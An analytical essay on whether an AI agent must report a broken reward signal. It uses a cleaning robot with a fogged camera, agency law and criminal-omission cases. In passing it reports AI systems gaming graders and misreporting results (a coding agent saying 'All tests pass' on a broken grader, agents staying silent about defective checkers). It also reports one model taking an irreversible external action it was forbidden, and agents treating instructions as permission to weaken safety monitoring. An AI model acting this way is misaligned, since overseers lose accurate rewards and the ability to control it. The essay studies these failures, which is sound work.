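Suppose another robot cleans the floor and ours certifies its scores. Our robot knows from its brushes that a shift deserves a 3, but it passes on the camera's 10. This is worse than keeping quiet, because our robot has vouched for a number it has good reason to think is wrong. Its duty to report the fault follows from its duty to certify scores accurately. Language models often do this kind of work, grading other models' answers in training and testing. A model that discovers a mistake in the answer key and keeps grading with it has failed to do its job.

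The robot in the original case is a worker whose function is to clean, and it's much less clear that this includes checking the camera that scores it. Similarly, many people would admire a student for pointing out that a teacher had added up her marks wrongly in her favour, but checking the teacher's arithmetic isn't obviously part of being a student. The robot also gains 7 a shift from the fault. Organisations usually try not to depend on people to report errors in their own favour, and an owner who relied on the robot alone to catch inflated scores would be careless. If the owner installed the camera to avoid taking the robot's word for how clean the floor is, it's odd to say that the robot's role includes vouching for the camera.

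A good reply to this is that the robot's reward differs from a student's marks or a worker's wages. Good marks are useful to a student in her life, and we allow her some room to look after her own interests. The robot doesn't use its reward for anything. Its owner uses the number to measure and train it, so a false 10 defeats the number's only purpose. If the robot has no interests of its own at stake, its "gain" from silence explains why it might stay silent but does little to justify it.

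The disagreement then depends on how we describe the robot's function. If its function is to clean the floor, it does its job by sweeping, whether or not there is fog. If its function is to clean the floor in a way that the owner can check and improve, it should also report anything that makes checking impossible. The second description seems better for a robot that is still learning from its scores, because being trained is then part of its function. That description is harder to defend for a robot that has finished training and whose scores are filed but never read.

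One agent can have more than one of these roles. A model that grades its own work to set its own reward is both inspector and worker. It has a duty to grade accurately but an incentive to grade generously, which is a good reason not to combine the two roles.

### When the technician has a duty too

Suppose the robot works one shift a night from Monday to Friday and the lens fogs up before Monday's shift. The technician has a duty to inspect the camera every Friday afternoon. The robot sends no report, the technician skips the inspection, and the five scores come out 35 too high.

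The owner has made a technician responsible for the camera, but the technician's weekly duty can hardly have replaced the robot's duty to report faults as they appear. An inspection on Friday afternoon would have corrected only Friday's score, which is 7 of the 35, while a report after Monday's shift would have prevented 28. It would make sense for the robot's duty to end if the robot had it only because there was nobody else to do the job, but the weekly inspection does nothing about the other 21.

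The robot might instead be a backup, with a duty to act only if the technician doesn't. This makes sense for repairs, because two parties who both adjust a camera can undo each other's work. But if the robot waits to see whether the technician comes on Friday, four false scores get through. An unnecessary report takes the technician about a minute, so it would be better for the robot to report at once, even if it is only a backup for repairs.

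Sharing the duty is also risky, because the robot may stay silent if it expects the technician to look on Friday, and the technician may skip Friday if the robot hasn't reported anything wrong. Moreau discusses "non-delegable" duties, which avoid this problem. The US army and navy treat a commanding officer's duty to look after her soldiers' safety this way, so it remains hers even if someone else is better placed to protect them. If the technician's duty is like this, the technician can't neglect it on the grounds that the robot checks the floor every night and the technician only once a week. And if the robot has a similar duty to report, it can't excuse its silence by saying that inspecting cameras is the technician's job.

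If the inspection were moved to Tuesday afternoon, either the technician or the robot could have prevented the same 28. If both failed, counting 28 for each omission would give 56, which is more than the whole inflation of 35, so the two figures can't be shares of it. An owner could still assign each party 14, but would need some reason other than the causal facts.

Things are stranger when prevention requires both. Suppose there is no inspection, and the lens gets cleaned only if the robot sends a report and the technician acts on it. Let R be 1 if the robot reports, and A be 1 if the technician is prepared to act on a report. Then

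inflation = 35 − 28 × R × A

The robot sends nothing, and the technician has stopped reading messages, so R and A are both 0. Changing R alone leaves the inflation at 35 because nobody would have read the report, and changing A alone does the same because there was no report to read. By the simple test, then, neither omission was a cause, and each party could avoid blame by pointing to the other's failure.

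That can't be right, and Halpern and Hitchcock's method avoids it. To test whether the robot's silence was a cause, we can suppose that the technician does read messages, in which case a report would have made the difference. The method allows this supposition because a world where both do what they are supposed to do is more normal than the actual one. Both omissions are therefore causes. McGrath's account seems to imply the same, since a report that somebody acted on would normally have prevented the false scores. The robot has a better excuse if it knew that nobody was reading, but even then it may have had another person to tell.

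When one agent hands work over to another, the duties can pass with it. Babcock notes that a caretaker can take over a duty of care from an earlier one by agreement. If a new robot takes over the hall on Wednesday, it also takes over the duty to report. But only the old robot has seen Monday's and Tuesday's scores, so it should mention the fog before it leaves. In Moreau's example, an officer who decides she can no longer fight in an unjust war still has to lead her soldiers to safety and explain herself to them before she goes.

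### Whether deployment can replace acceptance

The robot did not choose its role; its owner put it in the hall. If Simmons is right that imposed roles have no moral force, the robot has no moral duty to report the fog, whichever role its owner had in mind.

An agent may have tacitly agreed to a role's duties by starting work. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. The person must know that the situation calls for consent, know how and when to give it, and be able to choose without extraordinary hardship. A robot that begins sweeping when someone presses a button does not obviously meet any of these conditions. A language model that replies "Understood, I'll keep an eye on the cameras" comes closer, because someone clearly asked it and it could have declined. But if training has made it agree to nearly every harmless request, its agreement is weak evidence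 of a choice.

Hardimon's test gives a more favourable result. Telling people when equipment fails is a useful job, and most of us would judge on reflection that somebody ought to do it. The role of a robot built to hide faults from its owner would fail the test. The reading group example still raises a difficulty, because there a good role didn't bind the unwilling resident. But the resident had other plans for the evening, and the neighbours had no business interfering with them. A robot built to clean the hall has no other plans. If that removes the objection to imposing a role on the robot, it may also remove the reason for thinking the robot can have moral duties at all. If the robot has interests of its own, the objection comes back, and its owner must justify imposing the role.

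*Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* (2011) offers identification as a different replacement for acceptance. It argues that someone who identifies with a role has a reason to do its duties, because doing them brings meaning and self-determination. Developers could train a robot to describe itself as a conscientious cleaner, but we don't know whether its life would then have more meaning.

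None of this matters much for the causal question, since McGrath's account doesn't require a moral duty, and a chess program can break rules it never agreed to. What deployment does require is someone with the authority to assign the role. If the passer-by leans through the door and tells the robot that it is now in charge of the camera, nothing has changed. If the owner says so, the robot is the custodian from then on, and its silence about the fog falls short of what a custodian is supposed to do. (An order to report a particular fault would be a separate source of duty.)

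### What reliance adds

Reliance on the robot could create a duty even where its role is unclear. Babcock explains contractual duties partly by reliance. Someone who relies on a contract changes their position, for example by turning down other offers, and is worse off if the other side doesn't perform. Suppose the robot reported every camera fault for two years, so the owner cancelled a monthly check of the cameras. If the lens then fogs and the robot stays silent, the owner is worse off than if it had never reported anything, because the check due the following Tuesday would have caught the fog.

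But people can't create duties for others just by relying on them. Suppose the technician notices that the passer-by wipes the lens every Friday, and so stops inspecting it. Even if McGrath is right that a missed Friday would then be a cause of the false scores, the passer-by wouldn't owe anybody a clean lens, since they never invited the technician to rely on them and may not know that anyone does.

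So it matters who invited the owner to rely on the robot. If the vendor advertised that its robots report camera faults, the vendor invited that reliance and is the obvious party to hold to it. Babcock's general view supports this. He argues that people should be criminally liable for an omission only because of something they did earlier that helped bring about the harm, like signing a contract or taking in a child. The robot signed no contract, and the owner put it in the hall. If the robot itself tells the owner "I'll let you know if the camera fails", it has invited reliance, which makes a duty easier to defend.

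An invitation can also be withdrawn in advance. Babcock suggests that a sea captain may escape the usual duty to rescue people who fall overboard if he tells everyone before sailing that he won't rescue them. A vendor could likewise state on the box that its robot doesn't monitor the camera. The owner would then know to keep the monthly check, which is better than learning from five weeks of perfect scores that the robot wasn't monitoring the camera.

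A duty based on reliance is strongest when nobody else can see the problem. According to Moreau, the officer has her duty because she alone knows the details of the mission and her soldiers have to obey her. The fourth item on the list in *Jones* rests on a similar idea, since someone who shuts a helpless person away also prevents others from helping. A coding agent that works alone overnight may be the only one to see that its grader passes everything. If it has told its developer that it will check the test results, and the developer has stopped looking at them because of that, its duty to report the problem is about as strong as reliance can make it.

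## Duties that come from principals' instructions

A duty is easiest to establish when somebody has stated it to the agent. Suppose the hall's owner tells the robot, "Report any sensor fault to the technician." The owner is one of the robot's principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it is meant to follow. If the robot notices the fog and doesn't report it, it has disobeyed an order. The instruction is enough to establish the duty, whatever cleaning robots are for and whatever the designer had in mind.

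The order covers only what happens after the robot receives it. If the owner gives it after the second shift, and a prompt report would have got the lens clean before the third, the robot's disobedience accounts for three shifts, or 21. The first two shifts added 14 before there was any order to disobey, so holding the robot responsible for those requires another duty.

Even a plain order needs some interpretation. Any sensible reader of an order to report sensor faults would see that the owner wanted to hear about whatever makes the readings wrong, including the fogged glass. A very literal robot could decide that it has no fault to report, because the sensor behind the glass works perfectly.

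### An order to clean the floor

Suppose the owner said only, "Clean the floor every night." If the robot sweeps for all five shifts, it seems to have done everything it was told to do, since the owner didn't mention the camera. The robot may also pass a cracked window and a technician asleep in a chair, and it would be odd to read an order to clean the floor as an order to report both.

However, the floor isn't clean, and the robot's work deserves only a 3. If the robot knows from its brushes that it is falling well short while its owner sees perfect scores, its silence lets the owner believe it has carried out the order. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told its models to be explicit when they can't fulfil an instruction. A robot that admitted the floor was dirty would also reveal that something was wrong with the camera. But this argument depends on how far the work falls short. If the work deserved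 a 9 and the fog raised it to 10, the robot would have little to admit, even though the camera was just as foggy.

A coding agent's duty depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. "Fix the bug" resembles "clean the floor", because code that doesn't work fails the instruction whatever the grader reports. "Make the tests pass" is a harder case, because when the grader passes everything, the agent can literally comply by submitting an empty file. But a developer who writes this almost certainly wants working code and sees the tests as a way to check for it. If the agent replies "All tests pass" without adding that any submission would pass, it will mislead the developer even though the reply is true.

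A task instruction can imply a duty to disclose that the measure of success is broken, but the implication comes from what the principal is trying to achieve. The AI agent then has to judge how much the principal would want to know. People who act for others have long had the same difficulty, and the law of agency has rules for it.

### What a human agent would have to disclose

Lawyers act as agents for their clients, and directors for their companies. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The Restatement summarizes American case law and courts often follow it, but it isn't a statute.

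*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law to analyse AI systems. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that it knows or should know, if it knows that the principal "would wish to have the facts" or if the facts are material to its duties. The duty does not apply if the principal has expressed contrary wishes, or if providing the facts would violate a superior duty that the agent owes someone else.

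The fog meets both conditions if the owner uses the scores. An owner who trains the robot on them, or uses them to decide whether to keep it, would obviously want to know that they are false. The fog is also material to the robot's duties, since an owner who saw the true scores would probably tell it to clean better. If nobody looks at the scores, neither condition clearly holds, and an order to clean the floor does not imply a duty to mention the fog.

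The cracked window also passes the test, because most owners would want to know about it. This is less odd given that we would expect a human cleaner to mention it. The cleaner only has to make a reasonable effort to pass on what they know or should know, and doesn't have to inspect the windows.

An agent needs to know more to fulfill an implied duty than to obey an explicit order. To obey "report any sensor fault", the robot only has to notice that the camera's readings don't match what its brushes register. Under a rule like section 8.11, it also needs some idea that its owner would care. If nobody has told the robot what the camera is for, it could reasonably assume the camera belongs to the security guards. Kolt warns that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". The robot's logs are more likely to show what its brushes registered than what it understood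 about its owner's wishes.

A robot that is unsure what its principal wants could ask. Human agents must sometimes seek clarification, and Kolt discusses proposals to build AI agents that are uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. A principal who has to answer too many questions might as well do the job alone. In this case, however, asking would burden the principal no less than reporting, because a robot that asks whether its principal wants to know that the camera is fogged has already reported the problem.

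An agent may know about a fault without having the authority to fix it. Section 8.09 requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions. Under section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, that authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Sending a message is incidental to almost any job, but wiping the lens is less clearly so. The robot might treat it as part of cleaning the hall, but an owner who installed the camera to check on the robot may not want the robot to touch it. An order to clean the floor therefore implies a duty to report much more readily than a duty to maintain the camera.

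### What carries over to software

A robot isn't an agent in the legal sense, because it hasn't agreed in the way the definition requires and the Restatement's rule on who can act as an agent refers to "any person". Section 8.11 therefore places no legal duty on the robot, but owners and developers could use the section as a model for the standards they set.

The reason behind the section applies well to AI agents. An agent often knows things that the principal doesn't, and a principal who watched closely enough to learn them would lose much of the benefit of delegating. The fog makes this worse because it takes away the owner's main way of watching and leaves only the robot with the evidence. None of this depends on whether the robot consented. Consent helps explain why it is fair to make human agents pay for their breaches, but a robot with no money can't pay.

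The burden of proof carries over too. Kolt notes that the agent must show that it disclosed enough. A human agent may claim to have reported the problem in conversation, but a robot's messages leave a record, so if the log contains no report, the owner can be fairly sure that the robot didn't send one.

The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to AI agents. Under section 8.01, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, whom Kolt quotes, explains that an agent may not exploit gaps in its instructions for its own benefit or a third party's without the principal's consent. By that standard, an agent is not excused because the owner forgot to mention the camera. But the duty exists mainly to restrain self-interest, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests.

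An AI agent can fail its user without being selfish, because the companies that make the most advanced agents have interests of their own. Suppose one vendor makes both the robot and the camera, and trains the robot to report faults in every brand of camera except the vendor's. The robot gains nothing by this, but it is disloyal to the owner. A developer who wants to build in a duty of loyalty must first decide whom the robot should be loyal to.

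Agency law also determines whom outsiders can hold responsible. The Ninth Circuit's *4.8 Act of Agent is Act of Principal*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, treats an agent's omission within the scope of its authority as the principal's own. If the law extended this rule to robots, a hospital that had relied on the false scores could treat the robot's silence as the owner's, even if the owner knew nothing about the fog. The hospital could then sue the owner, but would still have to show that the silence breached a duty.

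### When principals disagree

An AI model often has several principals. Suppose a company builds a cleaning service on one of OpenAI's GPT models, and a hall manager gives the cleaning robot its daily orders. In OpenAI's terms, the company is the developer and the manager is the user. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, according to Newsroom America. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

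The 2025 Model Spec explains how a model should decide which instructions to follow. The model gathers every candidate instruction from the document itself and the messages it has received, and gives each the authority level of its source, from root down to guideline. It then discards instructions that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level one, that a later instruction at the same level has replaced, or that seem to be mistakes. It follows the rest. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version.

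Text and data that a model comes across while working have no authority unless a principal delegates some to them. This includes tool outputs, such as camera readings. If a robot's camera gives the floor a score of 10, the robot should treat the score as evidence about the floor, not as an instruction to carry on as before.

A model can fail to follow its principal's instructions even when they are clear. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a forum analysis, describes a model whose principal told it to do a benchmark task but not to post anything externally. The model put the task's protocol above this limit and took an external action that it couldn't reverse. The robot in the hall might face a similar temptation if the camera has a sticker with instructions to report faults to the manufacturer. If the owner has forbidden messages to outsiders, the robot should tell the technician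 about the fault and let the owner decide whether to contact the manufacturer.

Suppose the company has instructed the robot to report every camera fault to its service desk, and the manager says, "Ignore the camera." The manager may mean that the robot shouldn't chase the camera's scores, or that it should keep its brushes away from the camera. On either reading, the robot can obey both principals by cleaning as usual and reporting the fog. The instructions conflict only if the manager means that the robot should report nothing. In that case the robot should still report the fog, because the company is its developer and a developer outranks a user. The manager spoke last, but a later instruction replaces an earlier one only when both come from principals of the same rank.

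If the company had given no such instruction, the manager could cancel a duty that came from the manager's own order to clean the floor. But "Ignore the camera" may be too vague to cancel it. OpenAI holds that only explicit instructions can override defaults such as truthfulness. A manager who is tired of the camera's beeping also hasn't agreed to a week of false scores. Similarly, the Restatement requires an agent to disclose the material facts before a principal consents to disloyal conduct, unless the principal has indicated that they already know them or don't wish to. The robot could likewise mention the fog once and drop the subject if the manager isn't interested.

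If the manager instead wants fault reports and the company forbids them, the company's instruction takes precedence under the Model Spec's ranking, unless the root-level principle on oversight applies. The robot can at least tell the manager that it can't report faults, so that the manager can arrange another check.

Agency law suggests the opposite. Under section 8.06, an agent who acts for two principals in a transaction between them must disclose to each the facts that would reasonably affect that principal's judgment. The cleaning contract is a transaction between the company and the manager, and false scores affect whether the manager thinks the service is worth paying for. A human agent acting for both couldn't hide the false scores from the manager just because the company preferred it. OpenAI's ranking determines whom a model should obey, but people with little authority over the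 robot may still have a good claim to know about the fog.

### A principal who profits from the fog

Suppose a hospital pays the company £10 for each point the robot scores. Over five shifts in the fog, the company collects £500 instead of £150. The company knows about the fog and tells the robot to keep quiet about it.

Another report to the company would be pointless. Section 8.09 requires obedience only to lawful instructions, so if the company is committing fraud, a human agent wouldn't have to obey the order to help conceal it. But freedom to disobey doesn't create a duty to tell the hospital, which is the company's customer and not the robot's principal. Section 8.05 also forbids agents to use a principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes, which would at least complicate a report to the hospital.

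The case is easier to decide if only the manager profits, perhaps through a bonus tied to the average score. The company is then a higher principal that doesn't know about the fog and would want to. The robot should report the fog to the company, and the manager has no authority to release it from that duty.

If every principal wants the false scores, the 2025 Model Spec gives the robot no duty to report them to outsiders. It forbids models from making whistleblowing their own goal. OpenAI relies instead on automated monitoring and human review, and may then refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe danger to public safety. Inflated cleaning bills wouldn't normally qualify. This restraint makes sense because a robot with faulty brushes could accuse an honest company of fraud, and a competitor could feed it false readings to provoke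 an accusation.

The robot could still refuse to take part. Kolt notes that an agent should be honest with third parties as well as with the principal. By that standard, the robot shouldn't send the hospital a certificate it knows is false. But if the camera sends its scores to the hospital directly, the robot has no certificate to withhold, and the hospital goes on overpaying. Instructions are therefore a poor source of duties when the people who give them want the reward channel to stay broken. A duty to the hospital would have to come from another source, such as a statute or the robot's role as an inspector.

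### Permission to exploit a broken grader

Principals can also give permission, which can affect both what a model is supposed to do and what it learns. A model that learns to exploit a faulty grader in training may go on to misbehave in ways unrelated to graders, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) found that telling a model that exploiting the grader was acceptable changed how the behaviour generalised.

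A plausible explanation is that permission changes what a model learns from gaming a grader. A model that does so against its principal's wishes is practising disobedience and may become more willing to disobey elsewhere, whereas a model whose principal has said that gaming the grader is fine can do it and still be following instructions.

This would be a fact about how training works, and it doesn't show that the model without permission had a duty. People can train a dog to stay off the sofa unless they say "up", but that doesn't show that the dog has a moral duty to stay off. To know whether the model was supposed to leave the grader alone, we would still have to look at what its principals had told it and what they evidently wanted. The experiments also concern a model that exploits a grader, whereas the robot in the hall only stays silent. A closer test would train two robots in the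 fog, tell one that it needn't report camera faults, and see which was more likely to hide other problems.

Permission not to report also doesn't correct the false reward. If the owner tells the robot not to bother reporting the fog, the robot can stay silent without breaching any instruction, but the scores are still 35 too high. An owner might have a reason to give this permission if they want a robot with good habits, but an owner who wants accurate scores has a reason to insist on a report.

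Permission may also have a shallower effect than it appears to. Riché and nielsrolf argue in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026) that a confound affects results from inoculation prompting, the practice of asking for bad behaviour in training so that it doesn't appear later. A model may learn to connect the behaviour with the particular wording used in training, and so appear well behaved whenever that wording is absent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A robot trained with permission to ignore the fog might then report faults reliably in tests, but fall silent when a manager happens to use a phrase similar to that permission.

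A more immediate problem is that agents can infer permission that nobody meant to give. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Under section 2.02, an agent's reading of an instruction must be one a reasonable person in its position would reach, given the context and its duties to the principal. If a manager tells the robot to "get on with the cleaning", a reasonable cleaner would not take that as permission to keep quiet about the camera.

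## Duties that arise from the agent's own earlier conduct

Whoever creates a danger should take reasonable steps to avert it. Someone who accidentally knocks a ladder into the road can't leave it there, though a stranger who sees it may be free to walk on. In the example so far, the robot did nothing to fog the lens in the hall, so this principle gives it no duty. But suppose the robot can choose how to clean, and one night it chooses steam, which fogs the lens. Because it caused the fog, the robot then seems to have a reason to report it that a passer-by would lack, even if nobody designed, assigned or told the robot to report anything.

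Babcock quotes a general version of the principle, which the legal scholar J.C. Smith drew from an English case about a mattress. In Smith's version, someone who becomes aware that their earlier act has endangered another person or that person's property has a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, even if they were unaware of the danger when they acted.

### The smouldering mattress

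A man named Miller was squatting in an empty house. One night he lay down with a lit cigarette, fell asleep, and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. In a statement Lord Diplock later quoted, Miller told the police that he'd had nothing to put the fire out with, "so I just left it". A jury convicted him of arson, and he received six months in prison.

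*A Comment on R. v. Miller* (Ziff, 1984) explains why Miller's appeals were difficult. A crime normally requires a guilty act and a guilty state of mind at the same time. Miller was asleep when he set the mattress alight, and once he knew about the fire he did nothing to add to it. The Court of Appeal solved this by treating everything from lying down with the cigarette to leaving the room as one act. In the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, Lord Diplock thought that this approach and one based on a duty to act led to the same result (*R v Miller*, 1983). He preferred the duty approach because it was easier to explain to a jury, though he wanted judges to call the duty a "responsibility".

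As Ziff points out, someone who has created a danger has to take reasonable steps to reduce it but doesn't have to guarantee that no damage follows. Miller could have dealt with the fire himself or called the fire brigade. Likewise, a robot with no authority to touch the lens can call the technician.

The robot also has to act reasonably promptly. Ziff describes an earlier case, *Green v Cross* (1910), in which a farmer's trap for vermin accidentally caught a dog. The farmer went to ask whether the dog was his neighbour's and did some chores before he told the police, who freed it after two hours. The appeal court ordered a new trial, and one judge said that whether the farmer had done enough was a question of degree. By that standard, the robot could probably wait until the end of its shift to report the fog, but not until the end of the week.

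Miller's responsibility began when he woke and saw the fire he had started. Similarly, if the steam fogs the lens in the first of five shifts and the robot notices by the end of that shift, its duty covers the 28 units of false reward that a prompt report would prevent, but not the first 7, which came before it knew anything was wrong.

### Contributing to a danger

Miller started the fire alone, but in *R v Evans* (2009), a Court of Appeal case, several people had contributed to the danger. Gemma Evans bought heroin from a dealer and gave some to her half-sister Carly, who was 16 and had recently come off the drug. Carly injected herself and showed signs of an overdose, which Evans recognised because she had once had one too. Evans and their mother were afraid of getting into trouble, so they put Carly to bed instead of calling for help. They slept in the same room, and in the morning Carly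 was dead. A jury convicted Evans and her mother of manslaughter.

The mother had a parent's duty to Carly, but it was less clear that Evans had one. The trial judge told the jury that Evans could have acquired a duty only by supplying the heroin, and not by being Carly's half-sister or looking in on her during the evening. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It said that a duty to take reasonable steps to save a life will normally arise when someone has "created or contributed to" a situation that they know, or ought reasonably to know, has become life-threatening.

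Under English law, supplying the heroin could not by itself make Evans guilty of manslaughter, but it could still give her a duty. Similarly, choosing steam for the hall may be reasonable and could still create a duty.

The wording also covers shared causes. If the steam fogs the lens only because the camera's heater has failed, the robot has still contributed. A robot that could easily compare its brushes with its scores but never does might be one that "ought reasonably to know". However, the rule in *Evans* is about saving lives, and false scores rarely threaten anyone's life. *Miller* is closer because it concerned damage to property, but applying either case to false reward is an analogy.

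### Whether the earlier act must be wrongful

Neither Miller nor the farmer had to do anything wrong at the start to come under a duty. German lawyers have argued for decades about whether a duty should arise without initial wrongdoing. Section 13 of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Criminal Code* (1998) punishes people for failing to prevent a result only if they are "legally responsible" for preventing it and the omission is equivalent to a positive act. It doesn't list what makes someone responsible, but German courts recognise a duty from prior dangerous conduct, which they call *Ingerenz*. The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) does list the sources of responsibility, and includes "the creation of a risk".

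Hefendehl's lecture notes *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 2)* (2023) describe three positions on duties that arise from earlier conduct. One is held by a minority of scholars, who reject such duties altogether. They argue that people can't predict which of their past acts will make them liable, and that someone who has set events in motion often has no more control over them than a bystander. Their opponents reply that it makes little sense to forbid people to create a danger and then let them stand by while it causes harm. They add that the person sometimes does keep control, as when the owner of an unleashed dog could call it off a passer-by.

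German courts and most scholars require the earlier act to have been wrongful. Others think any act that increases a risk is enough, even a lawful one, and most people do feel responsible for harm they cause, whether or not they broke a rule. In one case, a driver who was within the speed limit hit a very drunk pedestrian. He ran back, saw nobody, and drove on, though he suspected he had badly injured someone. A lorry later ran over the unconscious man and killed him. The court held that the driver had no duty from prior conduct, because nobody had proved that he was at fault in the first collision. Germany also has a lesser offence of failing to help in an emergency, which applies to bystanders too.

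The rule the person broke must also exist to prevent the kind of harm that followed. Hefendehl gives the example of a burglar whose victim falls downstairs while looking for him. The burglar runs away and the victim dies. The law against theft isn't meant to prevent falls, so breaking it doesn't give the burglar a duty to help the victim.

In the hall, whether the robot has a duty to deal with the fog would depend on the house rules. If a rule forbids steam near cameras and the robot breaks it, the robot has that duty. If the rule instead forbids steam after ten at night because of the noise, breaking it doesn't create that duty. If steam is allowed, the robot is in the same position as the careful driver.

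The broader rule, under which even a lawful act can create a duty, seems better for the hall. The main argument for requiring a wrongful act is that it would be odd to permit something and then use it as a ground for severe punishment. Without that requirement, a person who lawfully injured an attacker in self-defence would be punished more heavily than a bystander for not helping him. This is a good reason to be careful about prison sentences, but it matters much less for a robot that only has to send a message.

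### The leather spray

A famous German case suggests that the requirement of wrongfulness is fairly weak. In late 1980, a company that made leather sprays began to receive reports that customers had breathing trouble, fever and fluid on the lungs. It changed the recipe and then a supplier, but the reports continued. At a meeting on 12 May 1981, the managers decided to commission more tests and improve the warnings on the cans. They would consider a recall only if the tests found a real defect or a provable risk to consumers. The recall began in September 1983, after the health authorities had intervened.

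In the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, upheld the managers' convictions. It held that putting the sprays on the market was wrongful, even if the managers had not been careless, because the law disapproves of endangering people's health. Hefendehl objects that a duty is meant to guide conduct, so a danger that nobody could recognise until later can't make an act wrongful. In his view, the court had in effect given up the requirement of wrongfulness.

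That objection seems right. If a robot couldn't have known that steam would fog the lens, it is strange to say that choosing steam was wrong. It would be simpler to say the choice was innocent and the robot has a duty anyway.

The judgment also helps show what such a duty involves. The managers had to act before chemists had identified the harmful substance, which nobody ever did. Similarly, the robot doesn't have to work out how steam reached the lens before reporting that the scores are wrong. Better warnings on new cans did nothing about the cans already in shops. If the robot goes back to using its brushes without reporting the problem, the false scores likewise stay on file, where somebody may later train on them. So the robot should also report which shifts they came from.

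The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that the burden of acting matters. It might have decided differently if customers had faced only minor harm and a recall had threatened the firm's survival, but the sprays brought in only about 6–8% of the firm's turnover.

### Judging the whole course of conduct

Leavens (1988) proposed dropping the requirement of a legal duty. He argued that duty is only an "imperfect proxy" for whether the person caused the harm, which is what matters. He proposed that courts stop separating acts from omissions and ask whether the person's whole course of conduct caused the harm. Miller's course of conduct, for example, ran from lighting the cigarette to going back to sleep next door, and it caused a house to burn down.

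This works well for the steam case. The robot fogged the lens, noticed, and kept quiet, and together these produced five shifts of false scores. We can count the silence along with the robot's other conduct without first establishing a duty to report.

Earlier conduct works less well as the source of a duty when the fog has nothing to do with the robot, because then the only relevant part of its conduct is the silence. *Anglo-American Perspectives on Omissions Liability* (Reed and Sarahne, 2021) explains that Leavens deals with such cases by asking whether the conduct departs from the normal state of affairs. That depends partly on whether people in similar circumstances regularly act to prevent the harm, and partly on whether society has a settled understanding that it relies on them to do so.

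The test of regularity works poorly for AI agents. The models in Gomez's experiment seldom disclosed their concerns about defective checkers. If most agents keep quiet about faults, then silence is normal, and by this test a silent agent is less of a cause the more other agents stay silent too. The test of reliance avoids this problem, but a settled understanding that we rely on someone to act is very close to a duty. So for pure omissions, Leavens seems to have replaced the duty with a vaguer version of it.

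Reed and Sarahne make a different criticism, that courts already consider the whole course of conduct and that the duty is still needed to give people fair warning. They cite a 2016 Missouri case in which Voss sold heroin to someone, helped him prepare it, and didn't get help when the buyer overdosed. The court considered all of this when it upheld Voss's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Fair warning matters for a robot too, because its developer can train it to report any fog that forms after steam cleaning, but can hardly train it to avoid courses of conduct that someone will later judge abnormal.

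Babcock distinguishes acts from omissions but connects them. On his account, someone who creates a danger begins failing to remove it at that moment and goes on failing until they know what they have done, so the failure links the earlier act to the later knowledge. His condition for liability is an earlier act that helped bring about the harm. If the steam fogged the lens, the robot that used the steam meets this condition, but the robot that only found the fog does not.

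### How much added risk is enough

So far the steam has definitely fogged the lens. In practice the robot may know only that fog is more likely with steam. Suppose that a clear lens fogs up in 2% of shifts when the robot uses its brushes, and in 30% when it uses steam. Then

added risk = 30% − 2% = 28 percentage points

share of fogging explained by steam = 28 ÷ 30 ≈ 93%

In 100 steam shifts that start with a clear lens, we expect the lens to fog in about 30. About two of those lenses would have fogged anyway, and the steam caused the other 28, assuming that steam never prevents fog that would otherwise have formed. So when the robot finds the lens fogged after such a shift, there is about a 93% chance that the steam caused it.

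The robot can't tell whether a given fogging is one of the two that would have happened anyway. Hefendehl discusses a German case with the same uncertainty. A driver doing about 120 km/h, where the limit was 100, hit a cyclist who may have swerved in front of him. He saw that the man was bleeding heavily but drove home, and the man died. He might have hit the cyclist even at 100, but the court held that speeding had given him a duty to help. Hefendehl thinks this punishes people for a wrong that may have made no difference. Even if he is right about drivers, the robot should report all 30 cases, because it only has to send a message. This principle doesn't require two of those reports, but they would still be useful.

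Steam is an easy case because it accounts for nearly all the fogging. The table adds other activities, with invented figures, and two possible thresholds for a duty.

| What the robot does | Risk of fog per shift | Added risk (points) | Share explained | Duty if the share must be at least half? | Duty if the added risk must be at least 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives past the camera | 2% → 2.001% | 0.001 | 0.05% | No | No |
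| Polishes the floor | 2% → 2.1% | 0.1 | 5% | No | No |
| Mops with water | 2% → 4% | 2 | 50% | Yes | No |
| Uses steam | 2% → 30% | 28 | 93% | Yes | Yes |
| Uses steam in a damp hall | 60% → 88% | 28 | 32% | No | Yes |

The two thresholds disagree about mopping and about the damp hall. Added risk is the better guide to whether the robot should have chosen that method, because it measures how much worse the choice made things. But once the lens has fogged, the robot needs to know whether its choice caused the fog, and the share measures how likely that is. If steam raised the risk of fogging only from 0.002% to 0.03%, choosing it would be sensible, but steam would still be the cause in 93% of the cases where the lens fogged.

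A threshold for added risk also has to specify a period. In a hall where the lens would otherwise never fog, an activity that adds one percentage point of risk per shift is well below a ten-point threshold for a single shift, but over 100 shifts it has about a 63% chance of fogging the lens at least once.

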